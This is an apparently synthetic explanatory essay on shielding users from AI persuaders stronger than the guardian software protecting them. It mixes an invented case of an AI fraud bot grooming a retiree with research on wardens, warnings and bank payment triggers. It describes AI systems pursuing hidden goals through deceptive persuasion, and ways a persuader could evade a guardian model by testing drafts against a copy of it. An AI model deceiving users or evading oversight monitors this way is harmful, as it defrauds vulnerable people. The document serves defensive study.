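# Protecting users from a more capable persuader without out-arguing it: friction, exposure limits and channel control

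## The problem of a guardian weaker than the persuader

Protection against persuasion is anything that software, institutions or other people do to stop someone from acting against their own interest when a fraudster or an AI system has talked them into it. Much of it relies on judging content. A spam filter, a fact-checker or a worried relative looks at what the other side has said, decides whether it is honest, and then warns the person or blocks the message. The rest controls circumstances, such as who may contact the person, how often, and how fast a large payment can leave an account.

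Judging content works only if the judge is good enough. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) that AI systems now out-persuade expert humans, including world-champion debaters, in text conversation. The software that protects an ordinary user will often be smaller, cheaper and older than the system trying to persuade them.

The *persuader* is the AI system or person trying to change what a user believes or does, against the user's interest. The *guardian* is whatever protects the user, whether software, an institution or another person. The *capability gap* is how far the persuader's skill at argument and planning exceeds the guardian's. A guardian uses *content judgement* when it decides whether to step in by reading and assessing what the persuader says. A *structural defence* acts on contact, identity, timing or permitted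 actions, without assessing whether any message is true or manipulative.

Jacob Steinhardt, in *Cognitive security as an AI safety cause area* (2026), uses "cognitive security" to mean people's ability to keep control over their own beliefs and actions. He writes that much of the harm so far falls on people who were already vulnerable, including the elderly, and he expects it to spread as AI systems improve. Older people already lose large sums to human fraudsters. According to the trade outlet HousingWire, Americans aged 60 and over reported $7.75 billion in losses to the FBI's internet crime centre for 2025, an average of $38,500 per victim. More than 12,400 of them lost over $100,000 each, and investment fraud was the largest category.

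### Ruth and Alan

In an invented case, Ruth is a 74-year-old retired surveyor who lives alone and has $240,000 in savings. In March she gets a message from "Alan", who says he used to work in the county planning office. Alan is an AI system run by a fraud group. For eleven weeks it asks about her garden and her bad knee, brings up her answers again at the right moments, correctly explains a change in the tax rules, and occasionally mentions an investment platform where it claims to keep its own money, which the fraud group owns. These conversations lead up to a single transfer of most of Ruth's savings.

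The guardian on Ruth's phone is a small language model that is allowed to screen calls and messages and to hold payments from her banking app. It is several generations behind the model that writes Alan's messages. Ruth can change its settings. Her daughter Nina lives four hours away, and Ruth's bank has a fraud team that knows nothing about Alan.

Human fraudsters already work like this. *In 2025, a 69-year-old Mesa retiree lost her home and savings* (Hindustan Times) describes "Susan", who got an unsolicited Facebook message from a supposed Navy officer. After a few weeks he moved the conversation to private messaging apps. A parcel of gold and cash was then supposedly stuck at customs, and a "diplomat" needed money to release it. Susan sent $1,200, and later $8,000, $55,000 and $6,100, selling her house during this time. She realised what had happened only when she mentioned the requests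 to her financial adviser while trying to get a car loan.

### The stages of an attack

Very little of what the fake officer did was argument. Dutilh Novaes (2023), a philosopher who asks whether arguments can change minds, holds that the answer depends only partly on their content and quality. People also have to notice a message, and they choose among sources largely by how trustworthy they seem. So an attack like Alan's succeeds only if several things go right, and a structural defence can act on each of them.

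| Stage | What Alan needs | Structural defence |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the user | A message on Ruth's screen | Refusing contact that she did not ask for |
| Be believed | Ruth's acceptance that Alan is who it claims to be | An out-of-band check, which confirms identity through a second channel that Alan did not supply |
| Keep contact | Weeks of conversation | A rate limit (how much per day) or an exposure limit (how much in total) |
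| Obtain an action | Ruth's instruction to the bank | Another person's agreement to large payments |
| Complete it | A payment that clears | A cooling-off delay, or a lock on transfers |

One more defence cuts across all five rows. It is *precommitment*, a restriction that Ruth accepts in advance and cannot lift on the spot.

The stages can also pass quickly. In Knowable Magazine's *When scammers target seniors*, Jane Isay, a former book editor, recounts calling a number that a pop-up on her computer gave her when she was 81. The man who answered said that thieves were about to take $35,000 from her account and that she must withdraw the money first. He told her not to ring the bank, because the thieves had taken it over, and to leave her phone on so that he could direct her. Not ringing the bank ruled out an out-of-band check, and the open line kept her in contact with him at the counter.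 The first branch did not have enough cash, so she went to a second. Without having to out-argue the man on the phone, the head teller there passed her a note saying that she was being scammed, that she should say nothing and that the police were on their way.

### Why parity matters

The most careful case for countering a persuader on content comes from AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, in an online exchange with Wei Dai. Dai doubted that people could avoid AI-built manipulation without cutting themselves off from the outside world.

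To choose a message as a manipulative move, the persuader has to predict that Ruth is likely to make the transfer if she reads it, for a reason she would not endorse. A guardian of similar ability can make the same prediction, which gives it grounds to hold the message back, attach a caution or lower the sender's rating. Christiano thinks this is clearest when the persuader generates many messages and sends the one with the greatest predicted effect, because an equally sophisticated guardian will predict the same effect.

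He cautioned that the defender occupies "the position of the interior", a phrase from writing on security meaning that it must cover every line of attack, while the attacker needs only one that works. But he also saw advantages for the defender, most of them structural. Attackers usually cannot force someone to look at information. He would ignore messages from strangers and have senders put down deposits or accept legal liability, so that even a failed attack costs them something. He said that filtering messages by their likely effect was the smaller part of his picture. The five stages also help a little, since the guardian needs to stop Alan at only one of them.

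Dai pressed Christiano on manipulation that looks like ordinary conversation throughout. Suppose the attacker drafts several messages an honest person might plausibly write and always sends the one that pushes hardest towards X. The defender sees only the message sent. It can tell that the message favours X, but perhaps not whether honest discussion would have favoured X just as much. Christiano thought this could happen only where the right conclusion depends on things that other people know and the user and her AI do not. That gives Ruth little reassurance, because whether the platform is sound depends on facts that the fraud group knows and she doesn't.

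Christiano acknowledged that even his side of this exchange assumes rough parity between guardian and persuader. Without parity, the guardian's estimate of P(X | Y) is less accurate than the persuader's, and a persuader that can model the guardian will look for messages that score high on its own estimate and low on the guardian's. If the guardian misjudges one effective message in a hundred, then a hundred of every ten thousand effective drafts will get through, which is plenty for eleven weeks of chat. The persuader has to know which hundred, but if the guardian is an off-the-shelf model, the fraud group can find out by running its own copy. The guardian could then be right 99% of the time on average and still be wrong about nearly every message Alan sends.

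Giving every user a guardian as strong as the best available persuader would restore Christiano's argument. But the guardian on every phone would then have to match each better model that somebody released or stole. Structural defences are meant to protect users even when their guardian is weaker than the persuader.

### Proposals that allow for a weaker guardian

A guardian weaker than the persuader can still help protect users by judging the content of a conversation. In an experiment in *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026), a weaker model that read the chat and privately advised the user cut an adversarial AI's success rate from 65.4% to 30.4%. That remaining rate is still high when a user could lose their life savings.

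*Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* (Tarsney, 2024) argues that non-agentic defensive systems, meaning AI that assesses and annotates statements without pursuing goals of its own, can help even against more powerful AI agents. Tarsney measures deception against the beliefs a person would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, with all the available relevant information and adequate time to think. He argues that it is easier to lead her towards those beliefs than away from them, because the honest side can show her the information and let her reflect. A deceiver has to counteract the effects of information and reflection while keeping its lies consistent with one another. He adds that most scams fool only a tiny fraction of their targets.

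These advantages have limits, which Tarsney concedes: a misaligned AI might need only one or two successful deceptions. Alan needs one transfer.

There is something in his definition for a guardian that understands very little, however. Of the two semi-ideal conditions, time takes no judgement to provide. A compulsory three-day wait gives Ruth three days to think whether or not her guardian can make sense of the platform's accounts. Tarsney also proposes some measures that are structural outright, such as routing everything an AI sends through a system that attaches a digital signature, so that it cannot pass itself off as a human. (A human accomplice could still copy the message out and hide where it came from.)

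A blunter proposal, discussed on AI safety forums, is to spend less time with the persuader. One contributor reasoned that the longer you argue with someone, the more likely you are to influence what they do, and urged readers to cut down on chatbots before superhuman persuasion arrives. As evidence, the contributor described their grandparents, bright people who had publicly committed not to buy a timeshare but had nothing to enforce that commitment. They accepted a free holiday that came with a few hours alone in a room with a salesman, and fell for the scheme. This is thin support for a claim about superhuman AI, and at least one reader replied that chatbots are too useful to give up. But users can follow the advice without being able to spot what is wrong with a persuader's argument, which they would need to do if they relied on judging its content.

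### Whether a rule can hold against a better arguer

Structural defences work because an argument can only sway someone who weighs it, so it has no effect on a rule that holds every first payment to a new recipient for three days. Even if Alan has a superb case for moving the money tonight, it stays where it is until the three days are up.

Scott Alexander, in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, defends something similar as a policy for people. He describes reading Immanuel Velikovsky's alternative ancient history and finding it obviously correct, then finding the rebuttals obviously correct, then the rebuttals to the rebuttals, for several more rounds. He concluded that he could not judge arguments in that field and should stop trying. The reasoning is Bayesian:

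posterior odds = prior odds × P(convincing argument | claim is true) / P(convincing argument | claim is false)

If false claims come with arguments just as convincing as those for true ones, the fraction equals one and hearing the argument should not change what anyone believes. A persuader far better than its audience pushes the fraction towards one on any subject it chooses. Alexander acknowledges that although people who never learn to disregard convincing arguments are more likely to become cranks or terrorists, only they can discover that something basic and unquestioned is wrong. A payment rule has a similar drawback, since it delays Ruth's honest investments along with Alan's fraud.

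Sceptics answer that someone can nearly always lift the rule, and that the persuader will talk to that person. Ruth can open the guardian's settings, Nina can approve the payment, and a bank clerk can release it. The 2026 forum post *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes an extreme case in which a politician's AI wants a longtime adviser out of the way. Over a month, the chief of staff remarks on the adviser's absences, a think-tank report questions his record, and constituents send emails opposing his advice. Nearly all of this traces back to the same AI, and the politician goes along with it because the AI has been right so often. The post argues that people who add friction by distrusting such a system will move more slowly than those who trust it and will lose out to them.

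The persuader can also get around the rule. An attorney quoted in the Hindustan Times report on Susan explained that estate agents cannot stop a house sale they suspect a scammer is behind, because if one agent withdraws, the seller can find another.

How much this weakens a given defence depends on how much trust and control the persuader has. The forum post assumes close to the worst case, a misaligned AI that is already a trusted adviser and controls most of what its user reads. Alan is a stranger with one message thread, has no history with Nina and does not write the bank's procedures. But it has had eleven weeks with Ruth, who controls the settings.

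So the dispute has to be settled one measure at a time, by asking whether getting past the measure requires something that greater persuasive skill does not provide.

A pop-up that asks "Do you trust this recipient?" fails because Ruth only has to tap "yes", and Alan is good at getting her to do that. A phone that accepts messages from "your bank" only with the bank's digital signature passes, because Alan would need the bank's private key, which Ruth doesn't have and so can't give away. Alan's operators might steal the key, but that takes a different skill, which the test doesn't cover. Nina's approval falls between the two. A skilled enough persuader would win her over too, but Alan would have no existing relationship with her, and she has no reason to like it.

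The three-day wait is harder to classify. Persuasion can't shorten it, so it defeats a script that depends entirely on haste, like the one used by the man on Isay's phone. But Alan has already worked on Ruth for seventy-seven days and can easily continue for three more, keeping her convinced throughout if the conversation stays open.

The test also has to include the easiest way around a measure. If Ruth can pay from a laptop that the guardian doesn't cover, the wait on her phone protects her very little. And if she can switch the guardian off in ten seconds, every measure that depends on it, including the signature check, protects her only as long as she can resist Alan asking her to switch it off.

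## What a weaker guardian can do by reading the conversation and warning

The simplest guardian to put on Ruth's phone reads Alan's messages and warns her when something looks wrong. It needs no cooperation from her bank, delays nothing, and leaves her free to ignore it. A structural defence is more trouble, so it is worth having only if it protects her where warnings fail.

### A private adviser

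Wachowiak and colleagues ran the experiment closest to Ruth's situation. Advice from a weaker model cut the persuader's success rate from 65.4% to 30.4%. The adviser, which they call a "warden", was an off-the-shelf Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the persuader was the stronger Gemini 3 Flash. After each message from the persuader, the warden either stays silent or sends the user a private note of two or three sentences with a level of risk and one thing to do about it. It can't block or alter anything.

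Each of the 120 participants made four decisions with an AI's help. They chose between two job candidates, picked one of three investment funds, decided how much access to their computer to give a coding assistant, and chose a bold or a safe business plan for a board meeting. In two of the four decisions, selected at random, the AI had a hidden goal, such as selling a poor fund that paid the broker a high fee, and in the other two it was honest. Some participants had a warden throughout and the rest had none.

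How much the warden helped depended on the decision. The persuader's success rate fell by 45 percentage points for the investment, 39 for file access and 38 for the board meeting. For hiring it fell by only 19 points, which was not statistically significant.

The warden also produced false positives. When the AI was honest, participants with a warden made the right decision 8.6 points less often. In the investment task, the warden flagged sound advice about expected returns as a possible trick, which reinforced the fears of participants already nervous about the worst case. Some of the wrong decisions did little harm, because participants who turned down a justified request for access to a folder usually offered something narrower, such as uploading the one file the assistant needed.

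The warden helped least with hiring. Hiring was also one of the two tasks where false alarms did the most damage, because the warden kept flagging ordinary discussion of the candidates as steering. That fits Dai's worry about manipulation that looks like normal conversation, since honest and dishonest colleagues will both bring up a candidate's weaknesses.

The 30.4% is also the success rate for a single conversation of about ten turns, and Alan can try again. If it made three independent attempts on Ruth, each with that chance of working, at least one would succeed with probability

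1 − (1 − 0.304)³ ≈ 0.66

The attempts wouldn't really be independent, since someone who has refused once may be warier the next time. But eleven weeks is long enough for many more than three attempts. The participants were also 30 years old on average and had no savings at stake.

### What a stronger guardian adds

Wachowiak and colleagues built COAX-Bench to test how much the guardian's ability matters. It contains 14 simulated scenarios in which a language model also plays the user. In each of seven model families, the strongest model played the persuader and the weakest played the user, while the researchers varied which model played the guardian.

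| Warden | Persuader's success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 34.7% |
| Weak (the same model as the simulated user) | 13.5% |
| Middling | 12.8% |
| Strong (the same model as the persuader) | 10.8% |

Adding a weak warden lowered the persuader's success rate by 21.2 percentage points, and replacing it with one as capable as the persuader lowered it by only another 2.7. Christiano's case for judging content assumed that the judge was roughly as capable as the persuader, but here a weaker one provided most of the benefit. One likely reason is that these persuaders relied on guilt and urgency, which a small model can recognise about as well as a large one.

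The simulation probably overstates how much the wardens help, though. In the scenarios both experiments used, simulated users followed the warden's advice against a persuader much more closely than people did. The loss in honest conversations was also larger, at 14.8 points.

### How much of the benefit comes from reading

The human participants with a warden knew that something was watching the chat for them, and that alone may have made them more careful. Wachowiak and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of this knowledge from the effect of the warden's advice.

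A generic warning shown before the conversation is a simple baseline for comparison. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested a short paragraph telling people that language models can be prompted to persuade and may present information selectively. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, reading it before talking with a persuasive AI reduced the change in participants' political attitudes by 48.1%. Also telling some participants which way the AI would argue had no detectable additional effect.

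The warden cut the persuader's successes by 54%. This result can't be ranked against the fixed warning's because attitudes to housing policy and choices between funds are too different. A guardian that reads all of Ruth's messages ought to work better than a fixed warning written without seeing them, but the human study of wardens had no group that received only a fixed warning to test this. The simulation did include such a group, and a full explanation lowered the persuader's success by 23 points more than a bare notice of risk, though these were the same obedient simulated users.

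Fixed warnings don't always work either. In the experiment reported in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), labeling the chatbot as an AI did not make it less persuasive. Support for a policy rose by 13.1 points with the label and 12.6 without it, although 97.8% of those who saw the label remembered it.

A more pointed warning failed in a setting closer to Ruth's. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot that always took their side. Some saw a banner above the chat throughout, warning that the chatbot might validate them even when they were wrong. Compared with people who saw no banner, they trusted the chatbot less, but they were about as convinced that they were in the right and no more willing to make amends. They also felt just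 as understood and cared for. Much of what Alan sends Ruth, such as questions about her garden and her bad knee, can make her feel cared for in this way, so a warning could make her think it less objective without weakening her attachment to it.

### Asking more of the user

If a warning is easy to dismiss, an obvious improvement is to make the user stop and think about it. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 150 people, who used a chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation. The conversations included ten scripted manipulative moves. In one, the chatbot praised a hotel at length but described a cheaper, better-rated rival in a single flat sentence.

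A second model read every exchange. When it detected a manipulative move, an animated dog beside the chat barked, named the suspected tactic and asked a question about what the chatbot had just written. One group could dismiss the question, while another had to type a reply before going on. Two more groups got only a briefing beforehand, and a fifth got neither a briefing nor warnings.

| Group (30 people each) | How often they followed the chatbot's steering |
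|---|---|
| No guardian | 71.7% |
| Briefing beforehand | 60.0% |
| Briefing, plus writing an example of manipulation | 59.3% |
| Timely warning that they could dismiss | 53.7% |
| Timely warning with a compulsory written reply | 63.0% |

Only the dismissable warning did significantly better than no guardian. Half of the people without a guardian chose the worse hotel, against 13% of those who could dismiss the warning. The group that had to write a reply did not differ reliably from either of the other two. With 30 people in each group, the experiment can't establish that requiring a reply made things worse, but it gives designers no reason to require one.

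The researchers suggest that writing a reply uses up attention that people need for scrutinising the message, though they did not measure this. Their error counts point to a plainer burden. In the writing group, the dog barked about 13 times in 28 turns, and about four of those barks came on turns where the researchers had scripted no manipulation. That is a lot of compulsory homework for someone trying to book a hotel. (It is also a different demand from the timed pauses in some banking apps, which ask the user only to wait.)

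People resisted manipulation without recognising it. Participants could flag any message they thought was manipulative, but 80% flagged none of the scripted ones. Those with the plain warning followed the steering least, yet they flagged hardly more than people with no guardian and did not report noticing more manipulation afterwards. Recognising a tactic didn't reliably help people resist it, either. They flagged the chatbot's claims to human memories or feelings more often than any other tactic, but still went along with them 73.3% of the time.

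People in this kind of experiment often don't notice that they are being manipulated. In the shopping experiment in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), a chatbot steered people towards products, and only 22.3% of them reported any bias. Asking users whether they can spot manipulation is therefore a poor test of a guardian, and measuring what they do afterwards is a better one.

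A guardian can change people's decisions without their noticing why. Poonsiriwong and colleagues point out that such a guardian is itself a second layer of persuasion, and that someone with bad intentions could use it to steer the people it is supposed to protect. They want it to be independently audited and to run on the user's own device.

### How warned users push back

Smith, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, studied what people write once they have been warned. In their experiment, 488 people asked for advice from an AI with a harmful hidden objective, such as nudging someone who asked about managing money towards high-risk decisions. About half used DISARM, an interface that tags manipulative replies. Clicking on a tagged reply highlights the manipulative phrase, explains the tactic and names the hidden incentive behind it.

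Without DISARM, people's beliefs moved 15.3 points towards the AI's objective on a 100-point scale. With it they moved 3.3 points, or 78% less.

The researchers then sorted the 1,927 messages that DISARM users had written. In 40.5% of them there was no resistance at all. The user disputed the substance of the advice in 28.4%, and in 24.0% tried to redirect the AI, for instance by asking for specifics or for the other side of the question. Only 4.6% challenged its motives. (A message could count under more than one heading.)

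Even after a warning that the AI might be manipulating them, people mostly carried on, and when they resisted, they often did it by arguing. Arguing worked well enough in this study, but the researchers had instructed the AI to back off when someone resisted, and Alan has no such instruction. If Ruth responds to a warning by asking Alan to justify the platform's returns, she gives Alan a chance to argue, which is what Alan does best.

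Smith and colleagues also worry about what they call a "protective honeypot", an interface whose warnings reassure people that it is safe to keep talking. Ruth might well give Alan another week because she expects her phone to warn her if anything is wrong. The experiment couldn't measure this, because participants had to send at least seven messages before they could stop.

### A persuader that looks harmless

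DISARM made the persuader write down its tactic before each reply and built its warnings from those notes, which no guardian on a phone will have. When the tactics had to be identified from the text alone, a language model barely agreed with human coders. Its kappa, a measure on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, was at most 0.106. Two human coders reached only 0.35 to 0.49 with each other. The 78% reduction therefore shows what good warnings can do, but not whether a guardian could produce them.

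The wardens worked from the text alone, but the persuader had no reason to hide its tactics. Wachowiak and colleagues published the persuader's general instructions, which don't mention a warden or tell it to avoid detection. It never saw the warden's notes, and the simulated users were told not to mention them. The 30.4% is therefore the success rate of a persuader that didn't know a warden was reading the conversation. One that knew could tone down the guilt and urgency, or test its drafts on a copy of the warden first, and would probably do better, though nobody has measured by how much.

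Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) come closest in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*. They had 15 language models act as customer-service assistants with a goal the customer couldn't see, such as getting someone to accept a $150 voucher instead of a $420 refund. The customers mentioned circumstances such as anxiety or being short of money. Some assistants also had instructions to keep the goal hidden and write like a neutral adviser.

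The researchers first asked whether detectors could distinguish a push that exploited the customer's circumstances from an ordinary sales push. Off-the-shelf language models averaged at most 62% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Small models trained for the task reached 79% from the assistant's reply alone, and 83% when also given the customer's message. This is a finer distinction than the wardens had to make, but Ruth's guardian is an off-the-shelf model and would often have to make it.

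Detecting whether a push came from a hidden goal at all was harder. Jiang and colleagues measured this by AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a random reply with a goal behind it above a random reply without one, so 50% is chance. On commercial models that the detectors had not seen in training, they scored 93.7% when the assistant pursued its goal openly and 53.3% when it was instructed to hide the goal. Two people who judged a sample of the hidden cases got 56% and 66% right. When other assistants hid the goal by giving only plain facts, the detectors scored 48.0%.

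Some results favor the defender. Detection of attempts to exploit the customer's circumstances stayed at about 90% even when the goal was hidden. Training the detectors on several styles of reply, including ones with hidden goals, brought the 53.3% back up to 84.3%. Open-source models also pushed their goal less often when they had to conceal it, in 26.2% of replies compared with 54.1% when they could push it openly.

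None of this helps Ruth very much. Alan has eleven weeks, so it doesn't need to push in even a quarter of its messages. Retraining the detector requires examples of the new style, and the fraud group can choose a style that nobody has collected examples of yet. Some of the messages that help Alan most contain nothing to detect. Its explanation of the tax rules was correct, and did harm only by making Ruth trust the sender.

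### How far to rely on the warnings

A designer still has good reason to install a small model that reads the conversation and warns the user. It is cheap, and it may stop half or more of the attempts by a persuader that isn't hiding what it is doing. The warnings should give a reason and be easy to dismiss.

Warnings should also be rare, but that is hard to achieve. In the group that could dismiss the dog's warnings, it barked on about four of the 18 turns without scripted manipulation. At that rate, if Ruth received thirty ordinary messages a day, her guardian would raise about seven false alarms daily, or more than 500 during Alan's campaign. Alan could then truthfully tell her that her phone flags messages from everybody, and use that to start persuading her to remove the guardian. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms but let more of Alan's subtler messages pass without a warning.

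The guardian's judgement should therefore only add protection. If it finds a conversation alarming, it can warn Ruth or hold a payment for longer than usual. If it finds nothing, the ordinary limits on contact and payments should still apply. Alan then avoids only the extra precautions by looking harmless. If the guardian could release a payment early when it found nothing alarming, Alan would only have to fool the weaker model.

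## Choosing triggers that do not depend on what is said

For ordinary limits to apply even when the guardian finds nothing wrong with Alan's messages, something else must trigger them. A *trigger* is the observable condition that starts a protection, such as a first payment to a new recipient. Ruth's bank can detect that payment without knowing that Alan exists, so writing better messages doesn't help Alan hide it.

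### What a guardian can observe

These triggers differ in what the guardian looks at. It can check the *relationship*, for instance whether a caller's number is in Ruth's contacts, or the *state of the device*, meaning whether a call is in progress or someone else can see the screen. It can also wait for a particular *action*, such as adding a recipient or raising a transfer limit, or add up actions over time and react to a *pattern*, such as most of someone's savings leaving within a day.

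Checking for an open call doesn't require software. Japan's Osaka prefecture decided to ban people aged 65 and over from using cash machines while talking on a mobile phone, because fraudsters there often pose as relatives or officials over the phone (The Japan Times, 2025). Anyone in the queue can see whether someone is breaking the rule. But the ordinance has no penalties, so it only helps people who will follow it even when the caller tells them not to. An official explained to AFP, in a story Daily Sabah carried, that it would be wrong to punish the victims or the banks trying to help them.

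Banks mostly use customers' actions as triggers. Since March 2026, DBS, Singapore's largest bank, has made digital customers wait 12 hours when they add a recipient, raise a transfer limit or change their contact details, according to The Straits Times' *DBS to impose 12-hour cooling period for adding new payees*. Its rival OCBC has done the same since 2022. Legitimate actions, such as adding a new plumber as a recipient, also set off this kind of trigger.

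### Android's warning during calls

When someone opens a participating financial app on an Android phone, a Google protection checks whether they are sharing their screen and are on a call with a number that isn't in their contacts. If both are true, a warning fills most of the screen. According to 9to5Google, it begins, "Scammers may be trying to access your finances through this call." A large red button ends both the call and the screen sharing. Anyone who wants to continue must wait 30 seconds.

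Each of the three conditions is ordinary by itself. People open banking apps, take calls from clinics whose numbers they haven't saved, and share screens with colleagues. Hardly anyone does all three at once for an honest reason, but a fraudster who wants to watch a victim make a transfer needs the victim to do so.

In *What's New in Android Security and Privacy in 2025*, Kleidermacher (2025) announced a British pilot of in-call scam protection with Monzo, NatWest and Revolut, along with blocks on changing some security settings during calls. In *Android expands pilot for in-call scam protection for financial apps*, published in December 2025, Google reported that the pilot had helped "thousands of users" end calls that could have cost them a lot of money. By then Google had extended the protection to most major British banks and started pilots in Brazil and India, and was starting one in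 the United States with firms including Cash App and JPMorganChase.

That is encouraging but hard to interpret. Google's announcement doesn't give the number of people who saw the warning or the number who waited out the 30 seconds and went ahead. Some of those who hung up may have been talking to a genuine helper, and some may have answered when the fraudster rang back.

Android also uses screen sharing as a trigger without the other two conditions. During a live session it blanks out login fields and payment screens, and in October 2026 Google began extending this from apps to Chrome and to web pages displayed inside apps, according to Help Net Security's *Android adds AI-powered scam alerts, hangs up on bank impostors* (2026). The broader trigger is practical because honest users lose very little, since someone sharing a screen with a colleague rarely wants the colleague to see their bank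 balance.

### Singapore's half-of-balance rule

Seven major retail banks in Singapore use a trigger based on how quickly money is leaving personal current and savings accounts that hold at least S$50,000. According to the Association of Banks in Singapore's *Banks to launch enhanced safeguards from 15 October 2025* (2025), the bank adds each digital transfer to the withdrawals of the previous 24 hours. If the total exceeds half the balance, the bank either holds that transfer for 24 hours or rejects it, and does the same with every later transfer. A held transfer goes through after 24 hours unless the customer cancels it. Customers in a hurry can verify the transfer with the bank through channels that vary by bank, such as a branch visit or a phone call.

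Suppose Ruth had her $240,000 in such an account, treating the dollars as Singapore dollars. If she sent Alan's platform $100,000 in the morning, the transfer would be 42% of the balance and would go through. Another $30,000 in the afternoon would bring the total to 54%, so the bank would stop the second transfer. The rule would protect the remaining $140,000, but the first $100,000 would already be gone.

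A real case followed nearly the same course. The Straits Times' *'They said I had to appear in court'* describes how fake officials told "June" in February 2025 to move at least 80% of her money to a new account for safekeeping. She had sent about half of that and was about to send the rest when DBS phoned to stop her. The half-of-balance rule wasn't yet in force, but if all her money was in one account, the rule would have applied at about the same point.

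Customers can't avoid the hold by approving a recipient in advance, as the Association of Banks in Singapore's *FAQs On Banks' Enhanced Fraud Surveillance Safeguards Against Rapid Account Draining* (2025) explain. This is inconvenient, but it denies Alan an easy preparatory step. Banks also hold transfers to the customer's own account at another bank, because they can't confirm who owns that account and scammers have sent money through victims' own accounts before dispersing it, according to Fintech News Singapore. Recurring standing instructions and bill payments to organisations that the bank recognises are exempt. A fraud group would struggle to register as a billing organisation, but a victim can set up a standing instruction, so a careful bank would exempt only those set up long ago.

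When Singapore's financial and telecoms regulators announced the duty behind this rule, they aimed it at phishers who empty an account without its owner's knowledge (MAS and IMDA, 2024). But in the first half of 2025, victims made or authorised the transfers themselves in 79% of Singapore's scam cases, according to *Written Reply To Singapore Parliamentary Questions On The Shared Responsibility Framework* (Gan, 2026). The trigger works equally well for both kinds of scam, because it depends only on how much money is leaving the account. But while a phishing victim who gets the notice will cancel at once, someone who still believes the scammer will probably let the payment go through.

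The rule also applies to each account separately, so a person with savings at three banks has three thresholds. Zaidi (2026) reports in *Singapore working towards industry-wide AI system to detect scams across banks* that Singapore's financial regulator will begin a study early in 2027 for a system that could detect suspicious transactions across banks.

### Why most alarms are false

The association chose the S$50,000 minimum partly because a lower one could produce too many false alerts. An example with invented figures shows how easily that happens.

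Suppose that 500 out of a million payments result from scams. The other 99.95% are honest, in line with the "more than 99.9 per cent" that DBS's head of fraud investigations gave in The Straits Times' *Who, what and why*. Suppose also that the bank's trigger is a large first payment to a new recipient, and that it catches 60% of the scam payments and 0.5% of the honest ones.

scams flagged = 500 × 0.60 = 300

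honest payments flagged = 999,500 × 0.005 ≈ 4,998

share of flagged payments that are scams = 300 / 5,298 ≈ 5.7%

The trigger is 120 times as likely to flag a given scam as a given honest payment. It still flags about 17 honest payments for every scam, because honest payments outnumber scams by about 2,000 to one and it flags half a percent of them. It also misses 200 scams.

Whether 5.7% is good enough depends on what happens next. If each flagged payment waits 30 seconds, the honest customers lose about 42 hours between them, or roughly eight minutes for each scam flagged. If each waits a day, they lose nearly 17 days for each scam flagged. The comparison can also be in money:

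highest acceptable cost per honest payment = (scams flagged / honest payments flagged) × share of those scams stopped × average loss

Suppose the average loss is $5,000. If the half-minute pause stops one flagged scam in ten, it is worthwhile as long as it costs each honest customer less than about $30, which it nearly always does. A day's hold might stop half of the flagged scams, which raises the limit to about $150. Waiting a day would cost most people less than that, but a few would lose far more. If one in twenty of the honest customers lost $3,000 because a house purchase or a business deal fell through, their losses would cancel out everything the hold had saved.

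If the average loss is $50,000, the limit for a day's hold rises to about $1,500. That is a good reason to reserve long holds for large sums, as the Singapore banks do.

Singapore's police work with a similar hit rate, but they respond with a text message, which does little harm if it is wrong. In September and October 2026 they and four banks texted more than 15,000 customers identified as possible victims and disrupted over 900 scam attempts, according to AsiaOne's *Over 900 scam attempts disrupted by police, banks* (2026). The operation disrupted about one attempt for every 17 customers alerted and prevented losses of over S$35 million. In the previous two months a similar operation alerted about 2,700 people and disrupted more than 400 attempts, or about one for every seven people, on the figures in CNA's *Over S$46 million in potential scam losses averted in joint operation* (2026).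 The other alerts were not necessarily all false alarms, because some of those customers may have been real victims who ignored the text.

### Combining conditions

A bank can raise the share of its alarms that are real scams by requiring a second condition. Suppose it flags large first payments only when the customer is also on a call with an unsaved number, and that 80% of the scams it was already flagging meet this condition but only 5% of the honest payments do.

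| What sets off the protection | Scams flagged, out of 500 | Honest payments flagged | Share that are scams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large first payment | 300 | 4,998 | 5.7% |
| Large first payment *and* a call with an unsaved number | 240 | 250 | 49% |
| Large first payment *and* a recently raised limit | 240 | 2,499 | 8.8% |
| Large first payment *or* some other trigger | 400 | 9,995 | 3.8% |

If the trigger requires the call, it misses 60 more scams but flags about 4,750 fewer honest customers. When 49% of flagged payments are scams, a one-day hold that stops half of those scams is worthwhile as long as delaying an honest payment costs no more than about $2,400, even if the average scam loss is only $5,000.

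The raised limit helps much less, although it is just as common among the scams. People who make a large first payment for honest reasons often have to raise their limit, and the table assumes that half of them did. A second condition is useful only if it is uncommon among the honest people who already meet the first.

In the last row, either of two triggers is enough to flag a payment. The second trigger catches 100 of the scams that the first one missed, but flags another 0.5% of honest payments. This adds many more false alarms, so the bank's response has to be mild.

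Requiring more conditions also limits the protection to one kind of attack. Alan contacts Ruth only in writing, so a rule that requires a phone call will never flag her payment, however precise it is on average. A bank can avoid this by attaching a short pause to the broad trigger and a long hold to the narrow one. *How bank combines AI and human intervention to stop scams*, a sponsored article in The Straits Times, describes roughly this approach at DBS. The bank sends an alert when a payment looks slightly unusual, and at higher risk it holds the money while staff try to reach the customer.

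### What to look for in a trigger

A trigger should be a condition that is rare in ordinary life and that the guardian can check without relying on the user's account. The Straits Times' *Fraud, scam claims against S'pore financial firms rise for third year* (2026) describes a 74-year-old woman who sent about S$1.2 million to scammers over two weeks. They had told her that she was under investigation and must keep it secret. When her bank asked about the transfers, she repeated the scammers' cover story that she was buying another property.

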